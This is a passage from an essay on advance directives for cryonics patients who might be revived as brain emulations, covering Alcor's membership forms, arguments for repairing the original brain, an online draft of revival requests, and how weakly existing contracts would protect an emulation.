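The closest existing documents to this kind of prior consent come from people who hope to be revived. In a 2018 issue of Cryonics magazine, its editor, Aschwin de Wolf, reports that Alcor lets members state their revival preferences. In the same issue, Merkle suggests that Alcor should provide forms for members who want to return as emulations, since they can't explain their wishes once they are frozen. He mentions that an organisation called LifePact had earlier drafted a "reanimation directive" with an addendum for preferences.

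De Wolf doubts whether anyone can yet give informed consent to a form of revival other than repairing the original brain. He describes the philosopher Alexandre Erler's argument that repair is the prudent choice because the patient would survive on any of the main views about consciousness and identity. A patient who instead has the brain discarded and an emulation started could die if they are mistaken about either. De Wolf concludes that members should not tell Alcor to throw the original brain away.

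One cryonicist posted a draft of their revival requests online for comments. They did not understand how brain cells produce consciousness and worried that uploading might lose something important, so they wanted to return as a biological being unless the people reviving them had solved that problem. They also offered their brain for experimental uploading if the researchers met certain conditions. A reader complained that the two requests seemed contradictory, and the cryonicist explained that anyone unable to meet the conditions should leave them frozen.

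This writer fears that the upload might not be conscious, so it makes sense for the writer to wait until scientists understand consciousness. Ines accepts experiments because she expects the emulation not to be conscious, so she needs protection in case it is. Proof that emulations are conscious would give the writer a reason to go ahead but give Ines a reason to stop.

The draft was more detailed than most. In it, the writer objected to software that independent people could not inspect, because a security flaw might let a stranger take control of the upload. In later notes, the writer planned to work against anyone who altered the writer's mind without consent, even if the altered mind approved. One reader thought it better to let the future self decide, including whether to go on living. A commenter also pointed out that the writer could only make requests, which a malicious reviver could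 ignore.

Official forms cover emulation in less detail. An archived version of Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* has members choose whether to preserve the whole body or only the head, what to do with badly damaged remains, how much to tell the public and who should receive any spare money. It has no question about how members should be revived. The accompanying *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement* commits Alcor to attempt revival when it judges in good faith that it can do so satisfactorily and at a practical cost.

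Other documents cover even less. The *Cryonics Medical Power of Attorney* records what treatment someone wants if illness leaves them unable to decide. The will template from the cryonics provider Tomorrow calls the signer's intention to donate their body "irrevocable", but an emulation, unlike a corpse, might change its mind. In *Advance Directives and Transhumanism*, Scarlato (2011) admits that it isn't clear what a transhumanist's directive should contain. He recommends appointing a sympathetic person to make medical decisions, but doesn't discuss who should speak for an emulation.

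None of Alcor's three forms lets members say how many emulations anyone may start, when someone may delete one, or what to do if one refuses an experiment. Even the online draft was mainly a request for good treatment, so it gave little guidance on what strangers could do to an emulation that disagreed with the draft.

No court has had to decide whether such a document binds an emulation, because nobody has made a human one. Existing contracts would give an emulation little protection. Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* let Alcor stop preserving a member regardless of the member's stated preferences, unless it commits wilful misconduct. If Alcor can no longer afford to continue, it must give the member's named contacts 90 days' notice. Alcor also warns that people or governments may challenge whether the agreement is enforceable.

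The terms give rights only to Alcor, the member and those to whom they may properly transfer the contract, so an emulation would have a better chance of relying on the terms if it could show that it was the member. It might then try to cancel the agreement, which a member must do personally, by registered letter. Two witnesses with no financial interest would have to sign the letter and state, under penalty of perjury, that the emulation was mentally competent and that nobody was coercing it.
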